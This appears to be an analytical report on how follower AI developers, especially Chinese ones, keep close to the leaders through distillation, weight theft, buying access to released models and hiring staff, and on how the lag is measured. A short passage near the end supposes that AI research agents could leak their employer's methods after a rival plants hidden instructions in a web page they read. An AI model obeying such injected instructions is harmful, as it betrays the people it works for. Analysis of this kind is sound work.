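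All of these figures depend on how many months of lead a given amount of compute provides. IFP's numbers imply that a tenfold advantage provides a lead of about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates one to two years. The size of the compute advantage is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about seven to one. The table shows what the different assumptions imply if Chinese models are really 6.5 months behind.

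| American compute advantage | Value of a tenfold advantage | Lag from compute alone, months | Months for copying and other causes to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 11 months | 9 | 2.5 |
| 16-fold | 11 months | 13 | 6.5 |
| 16-fold | 1 year | 14.5 | 8 |
| 16-fold | 2 years | 29 | 22.5 |

The seven-to-one figure includes chips that neither country's leading developers use, so it probably fits this question less well. Even without that row, following the leader could be worth between six months and almost two years.

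Copying is also only one possible explanation for the months in the last column. Chinese developers might use their compute better. ChinaTalk doubts this, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find improvements at least as quickly. But China has the researchers to do this. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, though many work in America.

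The estimates are also of little use for predicting what would happen if copying stopped tomorrow, because they describe how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had never copied and had otherwise done the same things. Developers who lost access to American models would put more money and people into their own data and methods, which would shorten the lag. But IFP treats a fixed compute advantage as worth a fixed number of months. If having fewer chips also slowed a follower's research, the lag would keep growing.

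### Why a copier may not overtake

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told the company's AI staff in July 2026 not to distil other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said distillation could at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. The Information reported that the motive was instead to avoid trouble with the White House. AI Under Heaven says ByteDance had already barred distillation of rivals' closed models since 2023.

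The small model of leakage supports the reasoning that LatePost attributes to Zhang. A follower that catches up has nothing left to copy, so to get ahead it has to do its own research faster than the leader. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese developers distilled Claude "just to be fast" instead of building their own infrastructure. Those developers may lack the infrastructure they need for their own research when they catch up.

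A student can still become better than its teacher at some tasks. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 60 per cent of the time. If the developer collects four attempts at each problem and keeps only the correct ones, it will have a correct solution to about 97 per cent of the problems. A student trained on those solutions might solve problems of this kind more reliably than the teacher does. But if the teacher never solves a problem, more attempts do not help. A developer can also train one student on the outputs of several teachers with different strengths.

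Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes a White House statement that distilled models always fall short of the original. He says this was true until early 2026 but no longer holds consistently, and cites the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. This is some evidence that distillation does not strictly limit a model to the original's level, though an advantage in one skill is far from leading the field.

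Copying can also be a first step toward overtaking the leader. One reader of AI Under Heaven thought China was doing in AI what it had done with solar cells, saving time and money by following the leader and then trying to pass it. Zhang's ban fits this reading. He admitted that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind, but ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while. Moonshot and other start-ups depend much more on keeping up.

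Some researchers at Chinese companies told Hindustan Times that recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have. AI Under Heaven raises the opposite possibility, that a Chinese developer might distil an American system capable of improving itself and never need to copy again. Distillation can probably transfer much of the skill such a system would need. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have gained most from following American ones in coding, and AI research is mostly software work. Coding skill is especially hard for companies to protect, because customers who pay for a working program have to receive it. But distillation does not supply the chips a self-improving system would use to run its experiments, or the tools for managing thousands of them.

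Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would close the whole capability gap at once, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Theft could also reach models that distillation cannot. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. ChinaTalk includes theft among the ways to follow the leader, and CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage separately from distillation as a way for China to make up for its shortage of compute. The thief would get one model but not the data and methods that will produce the next. In the small model at its starting speeds, a follower that drew level by theft would be about three and a half months behind again after a year. If the stolen model could do AI research, the follower would fall behind more slowly because its own research would speed up.

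### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 American companies made their models harder to distil, which offered a test of how much followers depend on copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of large-scale data collection. They also moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that had exposed the reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI reports that the people it asks to attack its defences used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 per cent.

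Anthropic expects its measures against copying to cost about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. If that estimate is right, a company can limit copying without the heavy loss of income that Christiano expected from hoarding.

A 90 to 99 per cent fall in collection would probably reduce what followers learn by a smaller percentage. Followers probably learn much more from the first million well-chosen examples than from the hundredth million. A 99 per cent fall would still leave the five firms with 1.9 million of their 190 million exchanges, and Anthropic found large gains from smaller quantities than the firms had collected. Anthropic can also measure only the collection it detects.

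Followers can also switch to copying a different model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of its Fable model, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model. How much capability leaks may therefore depend on the least protected of several strong models, and no single company controls how well all of them are protected. ChinaTalk calls the new defences potentially "game-changing" but doubts that they will last unless companies restrict access much more severely. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them.

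Reports of the effects began to appear in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that the gap could grow to about nine months, from three to six. It cites a report by The Information that the tighter defences were causing problems for DeepSeek, and one by Reuters that Zhipu had delayed its releases. Zhipu's reported difficulty, however, was a shortage of advanced chips. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a slowdown could come from either the defences or the chip rules.

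The nine months cannot be a measured result of the new defences, because a lag grows by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. Anthropic described its defences in October, so by late November they could have added less than two months to the lag, and the real effect would almost certainly be smaller. In the small model, where the follower starts five months behind, halving the leakage rate would eventually double the lag to ten months, but after three months the lag would have grown by only about three weeks. Stopping leakage entirely would add a month and a half in the same time.

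Measurement makes small changes in the lag even harder to see. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the measured lag moves in jumps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Models that Chinese firms released in November were probably also trained on data collected before the defences improved.

Comparing Chinese developers might separate the effect of the defences from the effect of the chip rules. ByteDance had stopped distilling rivals' models by July, so better defences should hardly affect it, but it rents advanced chips abroad, so the new rules could hurt it. If DeepSeek and Moonshot fell further behind ByteDance over the next year, that would suggest that copying had mattered a lot to them. If all three slowed down together, the chip rules would be the more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because ByteDance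 has more money and data than the start-ups.

Before the defences changed, Interconnected predicted that cutting off distillation would hurt independent developers more than those inside large technology companies. It argued that independents distil because they lack good data, while the others can train on data from the rest of the business. Anthropic has since named Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, as the biggest distiller it has found, so having plenty of data evidently does not stop a company from distilling.

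## Followers who automate research with released models

A follower can also use the leader's model to do research. Parker Whitfill, who studied compute bottlenecks with Cheryl Wu, has questioned why self-improvement would protect a leader that sells access to its models. Suppose the leader's model 6 builds model 7, and model 7 builds model 8. A follower that buys access to model 8 can use it to build model 9 without having paid to develop 7 or 8. Whitfill concludes that the follower is then ahead and has spent far less on research.

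That conclusion seems too strong, because the leader also has model 8, and had it first. If the leader sells model 8 on the day it finishes it, both developers start on model 9 at the same time with the same tools. The follower gets ahead only if it spends what it saved on improving its work on model 9. But even a follower that only keeps level is a problem for the claim that the first developer to automate its research will pull away.

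A follower can use the leader's model to write training code, run experiments and work out why one failed. Unlike distillation, this doesn't require turning the model's output into training data. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer list "uplift through US models" separately from distillation among the things Chinese developers get from the United States. Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't prevent this kind of help, since a working program is useful even if the follower can't see how the model arrived at it. But the follower has to keep paying for this research labour, while a distiller can reuse a good set of answers for years.

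### What the leader can withhold

People who replied to Whitfill expected the leader to keep its best model for its own researchers. It could sell a weaker model, a very capable but narrow one, or only the products its AI makes.

Leaders already keep models back for short periods. Anthropic began withholding Mythos in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to The Next Web (2026). At OpenAI, daily AI spending per researcher rose from about $160 in July to about $600 in late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff got the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it about six weeks before customers did.

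With Fable 5, Anthropic also tried to sell a model that was strong at most things but less useful for building a rival. It limited the model's help with tasks such as setting up the first stage of training, spreading training across many chips, and designing AI chips. According to The Next Web, Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, without telling users. Critics worried that this would hamper academic research, and one, Nathan Lambert, called it "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it.

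Such a restriction only partly slows a follower, because the older model is still useful. Suppose Fable 5 would make all of a follower's research four times as fast, Opus 4.8 would make it twice as fast, and Anthropic flags half of the work, which the follower then does with Opus 4.8. The follower's research as a whole would go about 2.7 times as fast. Anthropic could flag more, but much of AI research is ordinary programming, which its other customers also pay for. Selling only narrow products has the same problem, since a coding agent does much of what an AI researcher needs.

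Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposing the opposite rule. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard said that by definition the frontier would then stop advancing. In Whitfill's example it would still advance, because a follower could use model 8 to build model 9. The rule would then apply to the follower, and other developers could use model 9 to continue the research. Howard might not object to this, since Willison quotes him as saying that he would rather open up self-improvement than slow it.

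Another reply to Whitfill was that the leader could limit how much outsiders use its model, if automated research takes a lot of computation. A follower with 1,000 researchers who used AI at OpenAI's rate of $600 a day each would spend roughly $220 million a year, which is a lot for a start-up and easy for a seller to notice. But a large bank with thousands of programmers might spend as much, and a follower could spread its use over many accounts. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies.

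Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models. They probably restrain large American companies, which Anthropic could sue or cut off, but they do much less to restrain a company that buys access through a proxy abroad. Violations would also be hard to prove, because a training program looks much the same whoever wrote it. Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on the contract alone. It writes in its safety document for Fable 5, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, that technical safeguards avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms."

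### What an older model is worth

How much a follower loses by waiting for a released model depends on how quickly the leader's AI is getting better at research. Suppose the leader's AI makes research twice as fast now, made it 1.5 times as fast six months ago, and made no difference a year ago. A follower has the same chips, copies nothing from the leader, and is a year behind, so its own AI doesn't help yet. The leader sells each model six months after its own researchers get it, so the follower does research at 1.5 times the original speed while the leader does it at twice the original speed.

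If the leader's AI then stopped improving, the follower would reach the same doubled speed six months later and the gap would stop growing. Suppose instead that over the next year the leader's speed-up rises steadily from 2 to 3 and the follower's from 1.5 to 2.5. Progress can be counted in months of research at the old, unaided speed. The follower starts 18 months of progress behind, which is what the leader achieved last year at an average of 1.5 times the old speed. Over the next year the leader makes 30 months of progress and the follower 24, so the gap grows to 24 months of progress. In calendar time, however, the follower's lag shrinks from a year to about nine months, because the leader is now moving faster. The table repeats the calculation for other intervals.

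| Months between internal use and release | Follower's speed-up at the start | Capability gap after a year, in months of unaided progress | Time lag after a year, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 21 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 24 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 12 or more | 1 | 30 | 12 |

Each extra month of waiting before a release adds a month of unaided progress to the capability gap. The time lag still shrinks as long as the wait is shorter than the follower's lag. In the long run, the lag approaches the length of the wait.

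If a follower is twelve months behind, the leader gains nothing by withholding a model for longer than that, because the follower will have built one as good by then. A follower only two months behind loses nothing if the leader withholds its models for a year, because its own models are already better than the released ones. Withholding works best against distant followers, who are less of a threat to the lead.

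The speed-ups of 2 and 1.5 are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues provide a rough estimate to compare them with. They calculate from engineers' reports that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive. They think the gain would have to be 15 per cent a point for progress to keep accelerating by itself. At 9 per cent a point, a model would have to score a little over three points higher to raise the speed-up from 1.5 to 2.

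Assuming equal chips is generous to Chinese followers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it lets the United States run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, the same model would speed up Chinese research less. Renting the model helps a follower somewhat, because the AI researchers run on the seller's chips, but the follower still has to run its experiments on its own chips.

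### Open-weight models and delayed releases

Once a follower has downloaded an open-weight model, no leader can cut off its access, limit its use or see what it does with the model, though the follower needs its own chips to run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

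Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of two months for unreleased models puts the best open-weight model about five months behind the models leaders use internally. A leader that waited nine months to sell a model would then gain little over one that waited five. This assumes that test scores are a fair guide to usefulness in research, which is doubtful for models that developers have tuned to the tests. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is one of the firms Anthropic accuses of distillation, so open-weight models might fall further behind if distillation became harder.

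ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American developers kept building at the same speed but held each new model back for an extra six months of safety testing. Chinese developers would seem to catch up, because their seven-month lag behind released models would shrink to about one month. But ChinaTalk estimates that following the Americans is worth about six months to them, and the delay would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from. It therefore expects the true gap to hold, and perhaps to widen.

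The assumptions behind the table support the direction of this argument but give a smaller effect. A follower that starts nine months behind the leader's internal models and must wait eight months for each model, up from two, is about 8.6 months behind after a year. With the two-month wait, it would be 6.1 months behind. If it could use open-weight models that were five months old, the longer wait would set it back only a little over a month. These figures count only help with research, while ChinaTalk counts every benefit of following.

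The delay would also have to cover every leading developer, or followers could simply use the model of whichever company released promptly.

### What followers were doing in 2026

Chinese developers were also working on automated research. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted at a state-backed forum in March that no other trend in AI would matter as much in the coming year as "self-evolution". MiniMax said that its model 2.7 could update its own memory and build skills while running reinforcement-learning experiments.

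In September, Zhipu said it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or up to $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The company didn't say how it would divide the money between the two. In the same month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among others, published a five-stage road map without a timetable. At the first stage, AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and at the last it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

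The published results are much more modest than these plans. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ASI-Evolve, a system that proposes changes to a model's design, training or data, tests them, and uses the results to choose what to try next. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that a component ASI-Evolve designed raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. The gain was nearly three times as large, but New Atlas wrongly describes this as the system improving itself nearly three times faster. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always propose the experiment's purpose and core ideas.

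Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that another system, A-Evolve-Training, modestly improved a language model over four rounds of experiments. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" producing better and better AI was "nonsense", because it would also have to improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. That is a good objection to unlimited self-improvement, but a follower needs much less, since AI that speeds up part of its staff's work helps it keep up.

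Some followers are American, such as Cursor, which makes programming tools and also trains its own models. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, Lee Robinson (2026) described how Cursor releases a model, learns from users where it falls short, and uses those lessons to improve the data for the next one. This kind of loop depends more on having customers than on having the best model.

### How fast followers have been catching up

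*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it finds the least computation anyone had used to train a model at each of several levels of ability. The computation needed fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are combined. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. An earlier, widely cited study found only a threefold fall a year, but it covered just the first stage of training.

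A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's model after about 11 months at a rate of 20-fold a year, or about two and a half years at threefold. Across MIRI's interval, the wait ranges from six months to four years.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the method was unreliable, since the results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. He also thought it overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and newer models do more of their computing when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. But he agreed that threefold was too low, and his own forecast for one level of ability implied a fall of about 13-fold over the next year. Epoch AI, which also thinks threefold is too low, warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates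 almost tenfold.

MIRI's data mostly predate AI that could do much research, so they show how fast followers caught up when people did nearly all the work. If released models now speed up followers' research, as Whitfill expects, repeating the measurement on models from 2026 and 2027 should show followers catching up faster. Better distillation would have the same effect, however, so the measurement alone could not show which was responsible.

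## Would fewer human researchers mean fewer leaks?

A follower can also hire the people who built the leader's models. Researchers know which ideas worked and which failed, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs or start companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2026 the two companies were competing for the lead. Knowledge also spreads when engineers at different firms talk, firms share suppliers or partners, researchers publish, or spies pass on secrets, as informants inside the Manhattan Project did.

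If AI did most of the research, few people would know much that they could leak, so a leader might keep its methods secret for longer.

### What people carry between employers

Patents show some of this movement because they cite the earlier patents they build on. Researchers can compare the patents that cite an important invention with similar patents that don't. If 30 per cent of the citing patents came from the inventor's own region, but only 20 per cent of the others did, the knowledge probably spread more easily nearby.

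Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, studied citations to important semiconductor inventions and found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley. They also followed leading patent holders from firm to firm and concluded that these moves helped spread knowledge within a region. This is fairly good evidence that engineers carry ideas between firms, although engineers in a region with many job changes may also meet more often outside work.

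Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that knowledge of chip design spread locally but knowledge of chip manufacturing did not. One possible reason is that engineers can take their knowledge of a design to a new employer, but not the factory. AI research might become more like manufacturing in this respect if it came to depend more on a developer's automated systems than on what its staff know. But patent evidence reveals little about the methods firms keep secret, which matter most here.

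Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2005), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, measured how often people change employers. They used the American government's monthly employment survey, which since 1994 has asked people who had a job the month before whether they still work for the same employer. Their sample, from the answers up to 2001, was 2,972 men with at least four years of college who worked in the computer industry, in cities with many such firms. They left out women so that differences between the sexes would not affect the comparison.

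In an average month, 1.95 per cent of these men changed employer, and the rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley. Just under half of the moves were to another computer firm. Those moves averaged 0.9 per cent a month, and the rate was again 0.8 points higher in Silicon Valley. That works out at roughly one man in six in Silicon Valley moving to another computer firm each year, compared with one in eleven elsewhere.

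Because of a law from the 1870s, California's courts do not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor. The law might explain the high rates of job changing, since computer workers in Los Angeles and San Diego changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley. But when Fallick and colleagues counted only moves within the industry, only Silicon Valley stood out. They warn that local culture or something else about Californian firms could also be responsible. They also observed only people's moves, not what those people knew or told their new employers.

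Job changes can also help the leader. In the economists' model, several firms each design a component, and the firm whose design turns out best hires staff from the others to produce it. A leader that replaced its researchers with AI would lose less knowledge through departures, but would also gain less from hiring its rivals' best people.

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, which the study counts as part of Silicon Valley. If its findings still hold, staff movement probably helps American followers more than Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the top AI researchers who earned their undergraduate degrees in China are staying there to work. Those who stay give Chinese developers skilled staff, but they cannot bring back methods learned inside an American company. The amount of knowledge that researchers carry to China may therefore already be shrinking,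 even without automation. Statistics on where researchers studied and settled don't measure how much knowledge they passed on.

### How automation could close the route

Having fewer human researchers could reduce leaks because fewer people would know a developer's methods. If AI systems choose, run and interpret the experiments, a developer might need only a few people who understand the whole process. Other employees could keep the chips running or serve customers without learning anything useful to a rival.

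Automated researchers also don't resign. When employees leave, their firm loses part of the benefit of having trained them, and in the model of Fallick and colleagues this makes firms invest less in training. A developer that improves its automated researchers keeps all of that benefit unless someone copies or steals them. Automation could therefore give a leader more reason to invest, as well as help it keep secrets.

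Finally, a departing researcher's knowledge would go out of date sooner. Suppose it takes three months for someone to leave, join a rival and put that knowledge to use. If the leader's software gets twice as good every four months, it will be about 1.7 times as good by then. If automated research has made the leader's progress four times as fast, the software will be eight times as good.

But the same speed makes each departure more valuable to the rival. If one cuts a follower's lag from six months to three, the follower gains three months of the leader's progress, which is a factor of 1.7 at the old speed and eight at the new one. At the new speed the employee brings more knowledge, but it also goes out of date faster, so the follower ends up three months behind in either case. To lengthen the lag, the leader would have to delay the use of that knowledge, for example by paying people to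 stay away from competitors for a year, though a Californian company cannot force them to.

Nobody has measured what share of leakage comes from hiring and conversation, but the small model of leakage gives an idea of how much ending both could matter. At the model's starting speeds, a follower that closes a tenth of the gap each month stays five months behind. Ending both would lengthen the lag to a little over six months if they accounted for a fifth of that leakage, and to ten months if they accounted for half.

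In late 2026, AI could not yet do the most important parts of training a model on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" to METR, according to ETV Bharat. People still directed that work and knew a great deal about it, so they could still leak what they knew.

Automation has begun to change what engineers know. Anthropic says that Claude writes much of the company's code while engineers direct and review it. An engineer who reviews eight times as much code probably learns about more projects, but may remember less about how each one works. A rival that hired this engineer would get a good idea of what to build, but would have to work out more of the details itself or leave them to its own AI.

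### What Anthropic's redactions suggest

Anthropic says it removed evidence from METR's report because that evidence could speed up other developers. thezvi notes that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

At least some of the valuable knowledge seems simple enough to remember and repeat. For example, a rival that learned a particular shortage would not matter could stop spending money on it. METR's full report was only about 100 pages long. If it would help other developers, a few well-informed people could leak much of the same knowledge, no matter how much of the research AI had done.

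The redactions are evidence of what Anthropic believes, and Anthropic may be wrong. The company was about to sell shares to the public. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a safety reason as well as a commercial one, arguing that helping others go faster would worsen the risks that concerned METR. A cautious company might remove the same passages without being sure that any of them would help a competitor.

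Rivals learned even from the shortened report that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute. A developer that had doubted AI could speed up its research that much now had a reason to try harder.

Outside evaluators could also carry knowledge between developers. Amodei wants them to work inside the leading developers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, according to ETV Bharat. METR already tests models for several competing companies. Its agreement with Anthropic limited what it could publish, and similar agreements could cover other evaluators, but evaluators would still know things about one developer while they worked with the next. Whether this would ever help a rival is conjecture.

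### How knowledge could still get out

Having fewer insiders does not necessarily slow leaks, because each may know more. Suppose a developer's method has 20 parts, and a different group of ten specialists understands each part. Every month, 1.6 per cent of the specialists join the same rival, about the rate at which the men in the job-change study moved between Silicon Valley computer firms, and the developer replaces them. The table compares these 200 specialists with smaller groups of people who each understand the whole method.

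| Who knows the method | Average wait for the first departure | Average wait until the rival has all 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 specialists | 10 days | 22 months |
| 10 people who know everything | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 people who know everything | 31 months | 31 months |

Cutting the group from 200 to ten delays the first leak by about six months, but the rival gets the complete method 16 months earlier. Only a very small group delays both. In practice, departing researchers go to different employers, and a rival could guess some of the missing parts, so the specialists would protect the method less well than the table implies. Companies can also pay each of two people far more to stay than they could pay each of 200.

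Automated research would also leave better records. Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, whereas copies of an AI system that work together have to write down what they tried and why, or they repeat one another's mistakes. Those records would include the failed experiments that researchers rarely publish. If 1,000 AI researchers each wrote a million words a day, a year's output would be about two terabytes of plain text, which fits on a portable hard drive. A rival's AI could search the records for anything useful.

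People already carry far more data than that across borders. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with training data in their suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia and planned to train a model there and fly home with it. The data was their own, but anyone who had copied a leader's research records could carry them the same way. Someone who also took the model's weights would have both the AI researcher and its notes.

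A developer can guard written records more easily than what its staff remember. It can restrict who opens the records, watch for large downloads and keep the files off the internet. With few human staff, unusual access should also be easier to notice. The net effect is uncertain, because an employee who leaves in the ordinary way would probably take less knowledge than one does today, but a single successful theft could expose much more.

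Secrecy about methods also wouldn't stop followers from distilling the models that the leader sells. The leader could more easily stop publishing its research, though this may make human researchers harder to recruit. That would matter less if AI did more of the research, since AI researchers don't need a public reputation.

The AI workers might also leak information themselves. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It looked in part at how the agents worked together, which is hard to do without sharing information.

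Giving its employer's methods to a competitor would be a much larger step for an AI researcher. A rival might trick the system into doing this, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads while looking for ideas. A person would probably ignore such instructions from a stranger, but an AI researcher might follow them, and thousands of copies with the same weakness could have access to the same files.

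## Have the gaps between AI developers widened?

Two comparisons of American and Chinese models in the autumn of 2026 found very different gaps. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind the American leader on LiveBench, a collection of tests for language models, according to Mint. The gap had been 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. In November, Tom's Hardware reported scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, 38 per cent more than the 47 scored by the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

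Other analysts measure the gap in months. Their results for 2026 range from about two months to ten, largely because they measure different things.

### Epoch AI's lag estimates

Epoch AI's estimates go back to 2023 and use its Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how the index places models and tests on a single scale, with models ranked by ability and tests by difficulty. A harder test can then separate two models that both got nearly full marks on an older one.

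Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag by finding the best open-weight model available on each day and counting how long it had been since the best model of any kind was no better. The lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026.

That increase is smaller than the effect of how Epoch AI defines "no better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model needed the higher score outright, the average for 2026 would be six months instead of four.

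Epoch AI uses a different rule to compare Chinese and American models, counting two models as level if they are within one point of each other. Up to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Because the lag has varied this much, it could easily be a month longer for a few months without any lasting change.

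A small difference in score can greatly change the measured lag. When the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, it scored 149.94. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.00 eight months earlier, so a strict comparison puts GLM-5.1 eight months behind. The one-point rule treats the two models as level, which shortens the lag to less than five months, because the American frontier did not move clearly beyond GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

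### Other estimates

The programmer yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index instead. For each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones, he calculated how many months earlier a proprietary model had reached the same score. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

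Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro three to six months behind the frontier, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

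Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This estimate covers only cyber skills, although Tom's Hardware presents it as the gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

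| Period | Measure | Models compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, daily average | Open-weight and best model | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, daily average | Chinese and American | 7 months (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | Artificial Analysis, at release | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months | yaroslavvb |
| January to May 2026 | ECI, daily average | Open-weight and best model | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
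| First half of 2026 | Public tests | Chinese and American | 4 to 6 months | Hindustan Times |
| First half of 2026 | Private tests | Chinese and American | 8 to 10 months | Hindustan Times |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, at release | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Second half of 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 and closed frontier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| October 2026 | LiveBench score | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model | 81.1 against 83.4 | Mint |
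| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 against 65 | Tom's Hardware |
| December 2026 | Time to match a proprietary score | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 93 days | Raschka |

The table leaves out the nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware thought possible, because the article gives no method for it. The article started from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

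### Why the results differ

yaroslavvb measured each open-weight model when it came out, which is when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the weeks when followers have released nothing new. If a follower releases a model every four months and each one is three months behind at release, the lag grows to seven months before the next release, and the daily average is five.

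The choice of tests can matter even more. yaroslavvb's chart shows DeepSeek V3 as the furthest behind of all record-setting open-weight models, whereas SemiAnalysis treats it as the first to close the gap. SemiAnalysis compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the tests of the time, where DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. But OpenAI had built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Three months before DeepSeek V3 came out, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. Developers soon moved to tests that rewarded this, so OpenAI was moving ahead on new tests just as DeepSeek caught up on the old ones.

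LiveBench may now have a similar problem, because models that score above 80 out of 100 have little room left to improve. Even a perfect score would be only 23 per cent higher than DeepSeek's 81.1. The October gap was 3 per cent by score, but DeepSeek lost about 14 per cent more points than Anthropic (18.9 against 16.6).

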